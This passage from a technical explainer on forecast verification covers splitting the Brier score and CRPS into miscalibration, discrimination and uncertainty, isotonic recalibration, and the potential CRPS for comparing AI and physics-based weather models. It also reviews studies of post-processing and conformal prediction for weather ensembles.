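3. Score a constant reference forecast, which gives the overall distribution of outcomes every time, to get $S_R$.

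Then

$$S=\underbrace{(S-S_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{(S_R-S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast, so a larger value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

The event followed 70% of the overconfident forecaster's 90% forecasts and 30% of the 10% forecasts, so recalibration replaces 90% with 70% and 10% with 30%.

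| Forecast | Brier score | Right when read as yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 90% or 10% | 0.25 | 70% |
| Recalibrated: 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 70% |
| Constant: 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

Miscalibration is the original Brier score minus the recalibrated score, or 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. Discrimination is the uncertainty minus the recalibrated score, which is also 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. Recalibration lowers the Brier score by 16%, but yes-or-no accuracy stays at 70% because changing a forecast from 90% to 70%, or from 10% to 30%, doesn't change whether it counts as "yes" or "no".

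The uncertainty term cancels when you compare two forecasts for the same cases, but not when you compare forecasts for different places or seasons. Where an event happens on 10% of days, uncertainty is only 0.09, so a forecaster with no skill there can have a much lower Brier score than the one above.

The recipe gives the same kind of result for the CRPS. In the earlier simulation, where outcomes are drawn from $N(\mu,1)$, one forecaster knows $\mu$ but forecasts half the correct spread, and another has the right spread but is biased by 1. The table lists the exact expected values.

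| Forecast | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | MAE | MAE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct spread | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Biased by 1 | 0.835 | 0.271 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 1.17 | 0.80 |

Miscalibration includes errors in both the centre and the width of a forecast, and correcting either leaves discrimination unchanged. The MSE of a forecast of the mean splits in the same way. Bias and slope error make up the miscalibration, and scatter is uncertainty minus discrimination.

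### Isotonic recalibration

The overconfident forecaster used only two probabilities, so we could recalibrate them by counting how often the event followed each one. Real forecasters issue 37% one day and 38% the next, and few values recur often enough for this to work. The traditional solution is to group the forecasts into bins, but as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the results depend on the bins, which analysts choose more or less arbitrarily.

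Isotonic recalibration avoids the choice by assuming only that a higher forecast should never mean a lower chance of the event. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, starts by sorting the cases by forecast probability and treating each outcome as a group of its own, with a frequency of 0% or 100%. Wherever a group has a higher frequency than the next one, it merges the two and takes their joint frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall from left to right. Eight days are enough to show the steps:

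| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Recalibrated | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

The event happened on the 20% day but not on the 30% day, so those two days merge into a group with an observed frequency of 50%. The event didn't happen on the 40% day either, so that day joins the group and the frequency falls to 33%. The days at 60%, 70% and 80% merge in the same way. Replacing each forecast with its group's frequency lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.167, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Miscalibration is therefore 0.225 − 0.167 = 0.058, and discrimination is 0.25 − 0.167 = 0.083.

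Neither term can be negative. The algorithm finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities with the best possible Brier score on these cases. The original forecasts and the constant forecast are both non-decreasing sequences, so neither can score better than the recalibrated forecasts. Gneiting and Resin extend the split to forecasts of means and quantiles and note that other recalibration methods do not guarantee non-negative terms.

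In the first and last columns of the table, the method turned a 10% forecast into 0% because of one dry day, and a 90% forecast into 100% because of one event. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurance pricing, warns that isotonic regression overfits at the two ends and advises merging the outermost groups.

The recalibration is fitted to the same cases used for scoring, so it exaggerates miscalibration when the test sample is small. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on half the days and 30% on the other half, and both probabilities are exactly right. By chance, the observed frequencies will still differ a little from 70% and 30%, and recalibration will fit the difference. The expected miscalibration is 0.21 divided by the number of days in each group. With 50 days per group it is 0.004, but with 10 days it is 0.021, half the true miscalibration of the overconfident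 forecaster above. Discrimination also rises, by half as much. The exaggeration can be worse with many distinct forecast values, because the algorithm has more freedom to fit chance differences. Fitting the recalibration on separate data would remove this bias, but the recalibrated forecasts could then score worse than the originals, which would make the measured miscalibration negative.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and their co-authors account for chance by drawing a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequencies against forecast probabilities. If the forecasts were calibrated, 90% of the curves would lie within the band. Dimitriadis and Puke instead recalibrate with a straight line, which overfits less and lets them test whether two forecasts differ significantly in calibration or discrimination.

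### Reading the two qualities off a plot

To compare many forecasts, it helps to plot discrimination against miscalibration, with one point per forecast. Because the score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus a constant, forecasts with equal scores lie on parallel diagonal lines. The best forecasts are at the upper left.

Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the split to one-day forecasts of solar flares of at least a certain strength, issued by four institutions in 2016 and 2017. The uncertainty component is 0.211.

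| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Dublin forecast has the worst Brier score but discriminates almost as well as the Belgian one. Removing its miscalibration would lower its score to 0.159. The Korean forecast is already well calibrated, and recalibration would only lower its score to 0.177. To improve much further, the Korean agency would need better information about the sun.

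The result also depends on the score. Under the logarithmic score, the Korean forecast's miscalibration is infinite because the agency at least once gave zero probability to an outcome that then happened.

The forecast with the best score can be the worst calibrated. Dimitriadis and Puke compared daily forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on a stock-index future between 2008 and 2022. Banks use this quantile, a loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days, to measure risk. A model that uses price movements within each day scored 4.02, with a miscalibration of 0.27 and a discrimination of 1.83. A method that takes the 1% quantile of the last 250 days scored 5.11, with a miscalibration of 0.08 and a discrimination of 0.54. Banking regulators test for calibration, so they could reject the far better forecast and accept the one that reacts slowly to a crisis.

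### Three ways to split the CRPS

Splitting the CRPS requires a way to recalibrate whole distributions, and here the methods differ a good deal.

Candille and Talagrand's 2005 method is ideal in theory. It groups all cases with the same predictive distribution and replaces that distribution with the distribution of the outcomes that followed. The miscalibration term is then zero only for auto-calibrated forecasts, the strictest of the notions described earlier. But in practice every group contains a single case, which is also why auto-calibration can't be checked directly. The recalibrated forecast then puts all its probability on the observed outcome and has a CRPS of zero, so the miscalibration term equals the entire CRPS, however good the forecasts are. Grouping similar distributions would avoid this, but the result would depend on how they were grouped.

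Hersbach's method, from 2000, is for ensembles. Between the $\ell$-th and the next of $m$ ranked members, the forecast probability of a lower outcome is $\ell/m$. The method compares this with the frequency $\bar f_\ell$ of outcomes below the upper end of the gap, weighted by the width of the gap. In the slightly modified form that Arnold and colleagues recommend,

$$\text{miscalibration}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m-1}\bar g_\ell\left(\frac{\ell}{m}-\bar f_\ell\right)^2$$

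where $\bar g_\ell$ is the average width of the gap. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cases, so the method suits very large archives. Its weakness is that discrimination is whatever remains after subtraction, and the remainder can be negative. Suppose the members of a four-member ensemble are 0, 0, 0 and 2 every day and the outcome is always 1. The CRPS is 0.625, the miscalibration 0.125 and the uncertainty zero, so the discrimination comes out at −0.5. An unchanging forecast has no discrimination, and the right answer is zero.

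Arnold and colleagues use isotonic distributional regression, which extends the merging algorithm to distributions. One distribution counts as lower than another if, for every threshold $t$, it gives at least as much probability to an outcome of $t$ or less. For each threshold, the method records whether each outcome was $t$ or less and finds the best-fitting frequencies that respect the ranking of the forecasts. Together, these frequencies give a full distribution for each case. These distributions have the lowest average CRPS of any set that preserves the ranking, so miscalibration and discrimination are again never negative.

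A simpler alternative splits the Brier score separately at each threshold and adds up the parts. Because it ranks the forecasts again at each threshold, the recalibrated probabilities may not form a valid distribution. *Calibration in Context* (2026) similarly recalibrates each category separately when forecasts have several categories, which tests a weaker form of calibration than recalibrating all of them together.

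The isotonic method depends on ranking the forecasts, but the cumulative curves of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither forecast ranks below the other. If few forecasts can be ranked, the recalibration is barely constrained and approaches the useless result of Candille and Talagrand's method. Most crossings lie far in the tails, so Arnold and colleagues cut the distributions off there, at points that change the average CRPS by less than a thousandth. In one of their tests, this raised the share of comparable pairs from zero to about 90% or more. The method also slows down quickly as the sample grows, and they suggest it for fewer than 100,000 cases. It cannot split the logarithmic score, because the recalibrated distributions have no densities.

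The choice of method makes a large difference. Arnold and colleagues applied all of them to ECMWF's raw one-day ensemble forecasts of daily rainfall at Frankfurt Airport. The forecasts had a CRPS of 0.75 millimetres, compared with an uncertainty of 1.21 millimetres. The discrimination column follows from their figures by subtraction.

| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
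| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Isotonic | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Quantile by quantile | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Threshold by threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Miscalibration makes up 11% of the CRPS by one method and 45% by another. The gap is partly real, because the isotonic method tests a stricter form of calibration than the three below it. Some of it is probably overfitting, since the test period was only two years. A miscalibration figure therefore means little unless the method is named, and forecasts can be compared only on figures from the same method.

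### Rainfall in four cities

The Frankfurt forecasts belong to a larger study of daily rainfall in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, one to five days ahead. The raw forecast was ECMWF's ensemble, which then had 52 members, including one run at higher resolution. Arnold and colleagues corrected it using EMOS, Bayesian model averaging, a form of logistic regression suited to rainfall, and two versions of isotonic regression, used here as a correction method in its own right. They fitted each method to forecasts and observations from 2007 to 2014 and tested it on 2015 and 2016.

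The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. All the correction methods improved the CRPS considerably. EMOS and the logistic regression, which give the distribution a fixed shape, kept more of the raw ensemble's discrimination but were less well calibrated than Bayesian model averaging and isotonic regression, which allow more varied shapes. At longer ranges the CRPS worsened for every method because discrimination declined.

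This fits the general account of post-processing, in which the correction removes miscalibration but can lose some of the ensemble's information when it condenses 52 members into a few fitted quantities. But the raw ensemble's lead in discrimination may be partly an artefact. Distributions made of 52 separate values often cross, and each pair that the isotonic method cannot rank leaves it freer to fit the outcomes, which raises the estimates of both miscalibration and discrimination. For Frankfurt one day ahead, the isotonic figures imply that perfect recalibration would cut the CRPS from 0.75 to 0.41 millimetres, an improvement that a correction fitted to earlier years could hardly match.

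### Scoring point forecasts by their potential

Many weather models produce only one number for each place and time. Comparing them by RMSE favours AI models, because developers usually train those models to minimise squared error, whereas physics-based models have no such target. Comparisons also often use the raw output of physics-based models, which weather services correct before publishing.

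Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose recalibrating every model in the same way before scoring it. They fit isotonic distributional regression to each model's forecasts and the outcomes in the test period, which turns each single-number forecast into a distribution. The average CRPS of these distributions is the potential CRPS. It equals uncertainty minus discrimination in the three-part split, because recalibration removes the miscalibration. It is zero if the outcome never falls when the forecast rises, and it cannot exceed the CRPS of climatology.

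The regression uses only the order of the forecasts, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. A simulation with 10,000 cases illustrates this. The outcome is skewed and depends on a "weather state" between 0 and 10. All four forecasters know this state and differ only in the number they issue.

| Number issued | RMSE | MAE | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
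| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile of the outcome | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

The 90th percentile has a much higher RMSE than the mean, even though both contain the same information. When Gneiting and colleagues used the same four numbers to predict the square of the outcome, the 90th percentile had the lowest RMSE and MAE because it was the largest of the four. The potential CRPS was again equal for all four.

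They then applied the measure to global forecasts for 2020 from ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model and two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. When all three started from the same analysis of the atmosphere, GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days, so its advantage did not come only from fitting the RMSE well. Pangu-Weather generally beat the physics-based model for pressure and wind but not for temperature. When the models started from different analyses, the temperature ranking depended on which analysis served as the truth, and the differences were not significant at very many grid points.

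The potential CRPS of the physics-based model was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's full ensemble, with correlations near 1 across the globe. It was somewhat too low one day ahead and too high at seven and ten days. Fitting on the test data lowers the potential CRPS, while using one forecast instead of an ensemble raises it. The second effect matters more at long range, where the ensemble contains much information that a single run lacks.

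A model with an excellent potential CRPS can still mislead people who use its raw forecasts, because the score is calculated after recalibration. The measure also evaluates one variable at one place at a time, so it does not show whether a model's winds are consistent with its pressures.

### A weighted version for extremes

The potential CRPS averages over all weather, most of it unremarkable. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, restrict it to the thresholds that matter for extremes. For high values, the weighted score of a recalibrated distribution $F$ is

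$$\int_t^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

which is the ordinary CRPS with all thresholds below $t$ left out. The average still runs over every case, including the days when nothing extreme happened. A forecast that gives too much probability to values above $t$ on an ordinary day pays for it, so predicting extremes all the time brings no advantage.

Biegert and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution model with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on about 20 million forecasts for each variable and forecast range in 2020. They took the thresholds from the weather of 1979 to 2019, up to the highest value on record. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose. For values that broke the record for the calendar month, GraphCast beat the physics-based model for every variable and range. At the 99th percentile, FuXi was best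 in 28% of combinations of place, variable and range, GraphCast in 26% and the physics-based model in 19%.

An earlier study scored forecasts only where weather records were broken, and found the physics-based model ahead of the AI models. Biegert and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to calibration. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast averages, so its forecasts vary too little and seldom reach record values. Its highest forecasts may still precede the highest outcomes, and recalibration can recover that information. Biegert and colleagues tested this explanation on records from 2022, starting all the models from the same analysis. The physics-based model again did best when only observed records were scored. Under the weighted potential CRPS, it was best at short range but not consistently ahead at longer range. The AI models forecast records less often, so most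 of their errors were misses, whereas most of the physics-based model's errors were false alarms. When the scores were split, the changes in ranking came mainly from miscalibration and much less from discrimination.

Overfitting is a greater concern for extremes because they are rare. To check for it, Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration for two models on 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The models' ranking at the 1st and 99th percentiles mostly stayed the same. The gap between the potential and achieved scores was similar for both models but generally widened at more extreme thresholds, especially at short range, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the score.

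*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) supports the same conclusion for extreme heat. The AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble both before and after statistical correction. Three days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for record-breaking heat 24% lower than that of the raw physics-based ensemble. Correction improved the physics-based ensemble by roughly the same amount at every threshold but did not close the gap. If the correction removed most of the miscalibration, the remaining gap is mainly in discrimination, and correcting the same ensemble further would do little to close it.

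## What weather forecasters found when they compared raw and corrected ensembles

The Washington study corrected one small ensemble over one spring. Later comparisons cover other climates, larger ensembles and models built with AI. In nearly all of them, correction brought coverage much closer to its nominal level, but it reduced RMSE by anywhere from almost nothing to a quarter. Most of that variation came from differences in how biased the raw forecasts were, and some came from extra information that the correction used.

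### Separating spread from bias in Hungary

The Hungarian Meteorological Service ran an 11-member ensemble on a 12 km grid between April 2012 and March 2013. Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013), in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, tested Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and EMOS on its 42-hour forecasts for ten cities. The range of an 11-member ensemble should contain the observed value 83.3% of the time if it is well calibrated. The raw range contained only 61% of temperatures and 68% of wind speeds in the test periods.

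They fitted both methods to all ten cities together, using the previous 35 days of data for temperature and 43 for wind, and tested them on more than 300 days. For temperature, they ran three versions of BMA, all of which put a bell curve around each ensemble member. The first left the members' bias uncorrected, the second shifted the members by a constant, and the third corrected them by linear regression. The scores are in degrees. The MAE is calculated for the median and the RMSE for the mean.

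| Temperature forecast | Coverage | Average width | CRPS | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 60.5% | 3.98 | 1.23 | 1.57 | 2.01 |
| BMA, no bias correction | 85.1% | 5.71 | 1.11 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| BMA, constant shift | 84.1% | 5.51 | 1.10 | 1.53 | 1.98 |
| BMA, regression | 83.3% | 5.14 | 1.08 | 1.51 | 1.97 |
| EMOS | 86.1% | 5.61 | 1.07 | 1.47 | 1.94 |

BMA without bias correction changes the width of the forecast distribution but hardly moves its centre, although it can weight the unaltered control run differently from the other members. It raised coverage by 25 percentage points and cut the CRPS by 9%, while the MAE and RMSE fell by only about 1%. Adding the regression to correct bias cut the MAE by almost another 3%. It also narrowed the intervals by 10%, because they no longer had to be wide enough to cover the bias. BMA without bias correction accounted for nearly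 four-fifths of the total improvement in CRPS from the raw ensemble to regression-based BMA.

EMOS had the best CRPS and the most accurate point forecasts by MAE and RMSE, but its prediction intervals were too wide. BMA with regression was better calibrated. Its coverage almost matched the nominal level with intervals 9% narrower than those of EMOS, and Baran and colleagues preferred it overall for temperature.

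The wind results include a correction that made the point forecast worse.

| Wind forecast (m/s) | Coverage | Average width | CRPS | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 68.2% | 2.88 | 0.803 | 1.069 | 1.373 |
| BMA, gamma curves | 82.0% | 3.71 | 0.761 | 1.075 | 1.405 |
| BMA, truncated bell curves | 85.1% | 3.75 | 0.698 | 1.044 | 1.365 |
| EMOS | 88.3% | 4.03 | 0.743 | 1.040 | 1.363 |

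The gamma version of BMA uses a skewed curve that allows only positive values and applies the same straight-line correction to every member. It brought coverage close to nominal but raised the RMSE by more than 2%. The raw ensemble mean was only about 0.1 metres per second too high, so removing the bias completely would have lowered the RMSE by only about 0.3%, and an imperfect correction could easily raise it. In a closely related version of the gamma method, Baran and colleagues found that the corrected mean was 0.13 metres per second too low. A bias of that size adds only about 0.4% to the RMSE, so the fitted slope was probably wrong too.

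The CRPS of the version with truncated bell curves looks too low given its other scores. A calibrated forecast of this shape should have a CRPS of about 70% of its MAE. The ratio is 71% for the other two corrections but 67% for this one, so its large lead over EMOS may be overstated.

### When bias was the main fault

Santiago de Chile lies in a mountain basin, and its weather stations range from 145 to 2,750 metres above sea level. In *Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts of temperature in Santiago de Chile*, Díaz, Nicolis and colleagues (2018) corrected one-day temperature forecasts for 19 of these stations between October 2017 and January 2018. The forecasts came from a nine-member ensemble, produced by running one regional model with different formulas for the ground and the air near it. The members were systematically too cold at the four highest stations.

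Díaz and colleagues fitted BMA and EMOS to the previous 20 days, separately for each time of day. Their best method was EMOS with separate coefficients for stations below 400 metres, from 400 to 750 metres, and above 750 metres. They also tried grouping the stations automatically, but the algorithm often put the highest station in a group by itself, which left too little data to fit that group's coefficients. The table compares the raw ensemble with EMOS by altitude. The nominal coverage is 80%, and the errors are in degrees.

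| Forecast time | Coverage | CRPS | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 60.6% → 75.2% | 1.77 → 1.23 | 2.32 → 1.73 | 2.96 → 2.22 |
| 9 a.m. local time | 40.5% → 76.9% | 2.14 → 1.69 | 2.71 → 2.42 | 3.27 → 3.00 |
| 3 p.m. local time | 81.0% → 72.6% | 1.60 → 1.16 | 2.24 → 1.59 | 3.04 → 2.11 |

Overall, the RMSE fell by 25%, which is equivalent to removing a constant bias of almost 2 degrees, by the formula for the value of removing a bias. The gains in CRPS and MAE over the raw ensemble were significant in statistical tests that allow for correlation over time, but the differences between EMOS by altitude, ordinary EMOS and BMA were not.

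The usual pattern held at 9 a.m., when coverage nearly doubled and the RMSE fell by 8%. It reversed at 3 p.m., when the raw ensemble already had the right coverage, and correction cut the RMSE by 31% but lowered coverage by 8 points. An ensemble with an RMSE of 3 degrees can cover 81% of outcomes only if its members disagree widely, so the wide spread probably kept the coverage right despite the bias. Checking only the coverage would have suggested that the afternoon forecasts needed no correction.

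Díaz and colleagues did not publish interval widths, so their results do not show how much the correction widened or narrowed the forecasts.

### Current wind forecasts at ground stations

Raw ensembles still do badly at individual stations. Kocsis and Baran scored wind speed forecasts one to 15 days ahead from ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles on 79 days from September to November 2025. Both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than a climatology made up of the last 50 wind speeds observed at each station.

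A climatology built from recent observations can beat a modern weather model because the observations reflect how sheltered or exposed the station is, while the ensemble forecasts were for the nearest grid point. At short range, the raw ensembles trailed climatology by much less in MAE than in CRPS, so most of their disadvantage came from their probabilities, as expected from ensembles that are far too narrow.

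EMOS and quantile regression each improved the CRPS, MAE and coverage of both ensembles. The corrected forecasts were significantly better than climatology up to 11 days ahead, and the gap between the AI and physics-based systems shrank. Some underdispersion and bias remained. Raw ensembles spread out as lead time grows, and beyond day 10 the physics-based ensemble's range was wider on average than the climatological interval. At long lead times, correction made the intervals both narrower and better calibrated.

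EMOS generally had better CRPS and MAE during the first week, but quantile regression had flatter rank histograms and better coverage. Kocsis and Baran suggest that EMOS benefited from being fitted to each station separately, while the more flexible quantile regression needed data pooled from similar stations. For strong winds, the ranking changed after day 7, when EMOS, limited to a truncated bell curve, was significantly worse than quantile regression at forecasting the 95th percentile.

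The results cover only part of a year, and they describe versions of both systems that ECMWF replaced in May 2026.

### Extra inputs and narrower intervals

Neural networks can add information as well as correct errors. Baran and Mihalina trained several on ECMWF temperature forecasts from 2017 and tested them on forecasts from 2018, up to five days ahead, at 122 stations in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. All the networks used forecast temperature, cloud cover and wind. The larger ones also used the station's coordinates and the height difference between the station and the model's grid point. The prediction intervals have a nominal coverage of 96.2%.

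| Forecast | Coverage | Average width (degrees) | CRPS | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 69.6% | 4.36 | 1.198 | 2.081 |
| Network without station location | 93.6% | 6.98 | 1.020 | 1.848 |
| Network with station location | 94.4% | 6.61 | 0.949 | 1.758 |
| The same, with a penalty on width | 92.2% | 5.96 | 0.943 | 1.757 |
| Network retrained daily on the last 40 days | 96.2% | 7.87 | 1.009 | 1.957 |

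The network that used station location had an RMSE 16% lower than the raw ensemble's and 5% lower than that of the network without location. Part of the 5% may come from the first network's larger size and other added inputs, but the improvement is consistent with the earlier argument that a station's identity is information the raw forecast lacks. The network trained only on the last 40 days had almost perfect coverage but the worst RMSE of the corrected forecasts.

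Corrected intervals are often much wider than raw ones, and Baran and Mihalina tried to limit this. They trained each network a second time on

$$\text{CRPS}+0.006\times\text{width of the 96.2\% interval}$$

so that wide forecasts cost slightly more. The intervals became 8% to 12% narrower and the CRPS did not get worse. Baran and Mihalina argue that the penalty also pushes the network towards a better-placed mean. The evidence for this is thin. The RMSE fell by less than 0.3% in four of the five networks and by about 3% in the one retrained daily.

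The narrower intervals also miss more outcomes, which barely affects the CRPS. For the network with station location, the share of outcomes outside the interval rose from 5.6% to 7.8%, an increase of nearly 40%. In a calibrated forecast, the share would be 3.8%. The CRPS can't show whether the narrower intervals are worth the extra misses to someone who relies on the ends of the interval.

### Stations, grids and the size of the accuracy gain

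The table puts four of these results side by side. Changes are relative to the raw ensemble, and nominal coverage is in brackets.

| Forecast and correction | Coverage | Width | CRPS | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, wind, EMOS | 68% → 88% (83%) | +40% | −7% | −3% | −1% |
| Hungary, temperature, EMOS | 61% → 86% (83%) | +41% | −13% | −6% | −4% |
| Western Europe, temperature, network with station location | 70% → 94% (96%) | +52% | −21% | not published | −16% |
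| Santiago, temperature, EMOS by altitude | 61% → 75% (80%) | not published | −31% | −26% | −25% |

Raw coverage was similar in all four cases, between 61% and 70%, so it doesn't indicate how much a correction will improve accuracy. Accuracy improved a lot where the terrain caused a steady bias or the correction used more information about the site, and only a little where the average error was already small, as in the Hungarian wind forecasts.

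Forecasters can check a forecast against station measurements or against an analysis, which combines observations with a model to estimate the weather on a regular grid. The choice affects how much bias there is to remove. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used both in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*. They ran the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction system on three sets of ECMWF forecasts: a single run of an AI model, a single high-resolution physics-based run, and the physics-based ensemble. The system corrected the bias against an analysis with a grid of about 4 km, using data from the previous 30 days. They scored the results from April to July 2024 at 569 weather stations.

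Correction generally lowered the mean squared error for temperature, humidity (measured as dew point) and wind speed, and the AI model improved about as much as the physics-based ones. In some cases the corrected forecast was as accurate as a raw forecast made a few days later. The percentage reductions in RMSE were about half as large as those in mean squared error.

Some bias remained at the stations because the analysis has its own biases. The remaining bias also drifted with the forecast range. Trotta and colleagues suggest this happens because, for a forecast ten days ahead, the most recent errors available for training are much older relative to the day being forecast. The season may have changed in the meantime.

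The system moves the forecast to a finer grid, adjusts temperature for altitude, removes bias, smooths the probabilities and recalibrates them, so the gain in accuracy does not come from bias correction alone. Trotta and colleagues report the CRPS only for corrected forecasts, so the improvement in the probabilities is unknown.

They also found that a weighted average of all three corrected forecasts had a significantly lower squared error and CRPS than an average of the two physics-based ones. Accuracy improved because the AI model added information, but calibration did not improve. Averaging probability forecasts does not preserve calibration, even if each forecast is calibrated. The three-way blend was also less sharp.

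### Changing only the spread

Walt and colleagues widened their AI ensemble, Xaurora, without changing the ensemble mean, so the whole gain in CRPS came from the spread. They split each member's departure from the mean into patterns of different sizes, from waves that span the planet to features near the grid scale, and scaled each pattern by its own factor, which also varies with the forecast range. Simpler member-by-member correction uses one factor for the whole departure. They fitted the factors on 2021 and tested them on 2022, using ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather, as the truth. The large patterns needed the most widening.

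The largest gain in CRPS, 15% for temperature near the ground, came at short range. Walt and colleagues' published scores relative to ECMWF's ensemble imply gains of about 10% at three days, 8% at five and 2.5% at ten.

The published results also include an apparent improvement in RMSE, although the ensemble mean did not change. Walt and colleagues use an "unbiased" RMSE, which estimates the error that the mean of an infinitely large ensemble would have. It subtracts the ensemble variance divided by the number of members from the squared error, so a larger spread lowers the score. With ten members, a squared error of 1 and a spread of 0.5, the unbiased RMSE is 0.987. Raising the spread to 0.95 lowers it to 0.954, a 3% improvement with the same point forecast. Walt and colleagues say that the increase in spread produces the improvement, but a reader who saw only the scores could think the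 point forecast had become more accurate.

Because the factors do not depend on location or the day's weather, the correction adds the most spread where the members already disagree and little where they agree too closely. Forecasts for regions with very low spread stayed overconfident, even though the average spread now matched the average error.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

EMOS and neural networks usually improve coverage but do not guarantee it. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) applied a method with a mathematical guarantee to Google DeepMind's GenCast, ECMWF's AI ensemble, and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with learned components.

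To make a 90% interval, the method takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ensemble and moves both outwards by a padding $c$, which can be negative. Once the outcome is known, it updates the padding:

$$c_{\text{new}}=c_{\text{old}}+\eta\,(\text{miss}-0.1)$$

"Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets how fast the padding adjusts. If $\eta$ is 0.1 degrees, a miss adds 0.09 degrees to the padding at each end and a hit removes 0.01. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, so the padding stays level only if 10% of cases are misses.

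Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts gives an exact result:

$$\text{miss rate}=0.1+\frac{c_{\text{end}}-c_{\text{start}}}{\eta\,T}$$

If the padding has grown by 2 degrees after 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate is 12%. The last term goes to zero as $T$ grows, provided the padding stays bounded. This requires no assumption about the shape of the errors or whether they change over time.

The guarantee covers the long-run average for one place, one variable, one forecast range and one nominal level, and it can be weak over short periods. If temperatures and raw percentiles can lie anywhere in a 60-degree range, the general limit that Asch and colleagues prove allows the miss rate over 1,000 five-day forecasts to differ from 10% by as much as 60 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Their version adjusts the percentile instead of the padding in degrees, so one step size suits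 every climate. In practice, average coverage came within one percentage point of its target within days.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure a useful forecast, because padding can bring a very poor forecast to 90% coverage by making its intervals wide. Nor does it ensure 90% coverage on any particular kind of day. Asch and colleagues tested days on which the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. Raw coverage was worse on those days than overall, and the method helped with extreme temperatures but only marginally with extreme rain. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable because they selected the days by outcome, and even a perfect forecast fails such a test.

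From 2022 to 2024, the method gave nearly exact coverage at every nominal level and at ranges from one to 15 days. EMOS, fitted to the last 30 days, also generally improved calibration but came less close, although Asch and colleagues concede that careful tuning might make it more competitive. Coverage stayed too high in a few places. In very dry regions, for example, the raw interval and the observed rainfall are often all zero, and an interval of zero width can't be narrowed.

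The CRPS hardly changed, as expected. By the Gaussian formula, widening a nominal 90% interval that covers 80% of outcomes to its proper width improves the CRPS by only about 1.3%. The method also pads both ends of the interval equally, so it cannot remove a bias. The models trained on ERA5, which was also the truth in most of these tests, so their bias against it should be smaller than against thermometer readings.

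The method treats each place and variable separately, so it does not preserve the tendency of neighbouring towns to be warm on the same day. This matters when forecasting a total, such as a region's electricity demand.

### Designs that can tell bias from spread

Comparing raw forecasts with fully corrected ones doesn't show whether coverage improved because the bias was corrected or because the spread was widened, since a bias and a narrow spread both lower coverage. The Santiago, western European and 2025 wind studies all have this design. Comparing the reductions in CRPS and RMSE helps somewhat, because the two fall by the same percentage if the spread ratio stays fixed. EMOS cut the CRPS of Hungarian temperature forecasts by 13% and the RMSE by 4%, which suggests that the main fault was in the spread. In Santiago, the reductions were 31% and 25%, which suggests that the main fault was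 in the centre of the forecast distribution.

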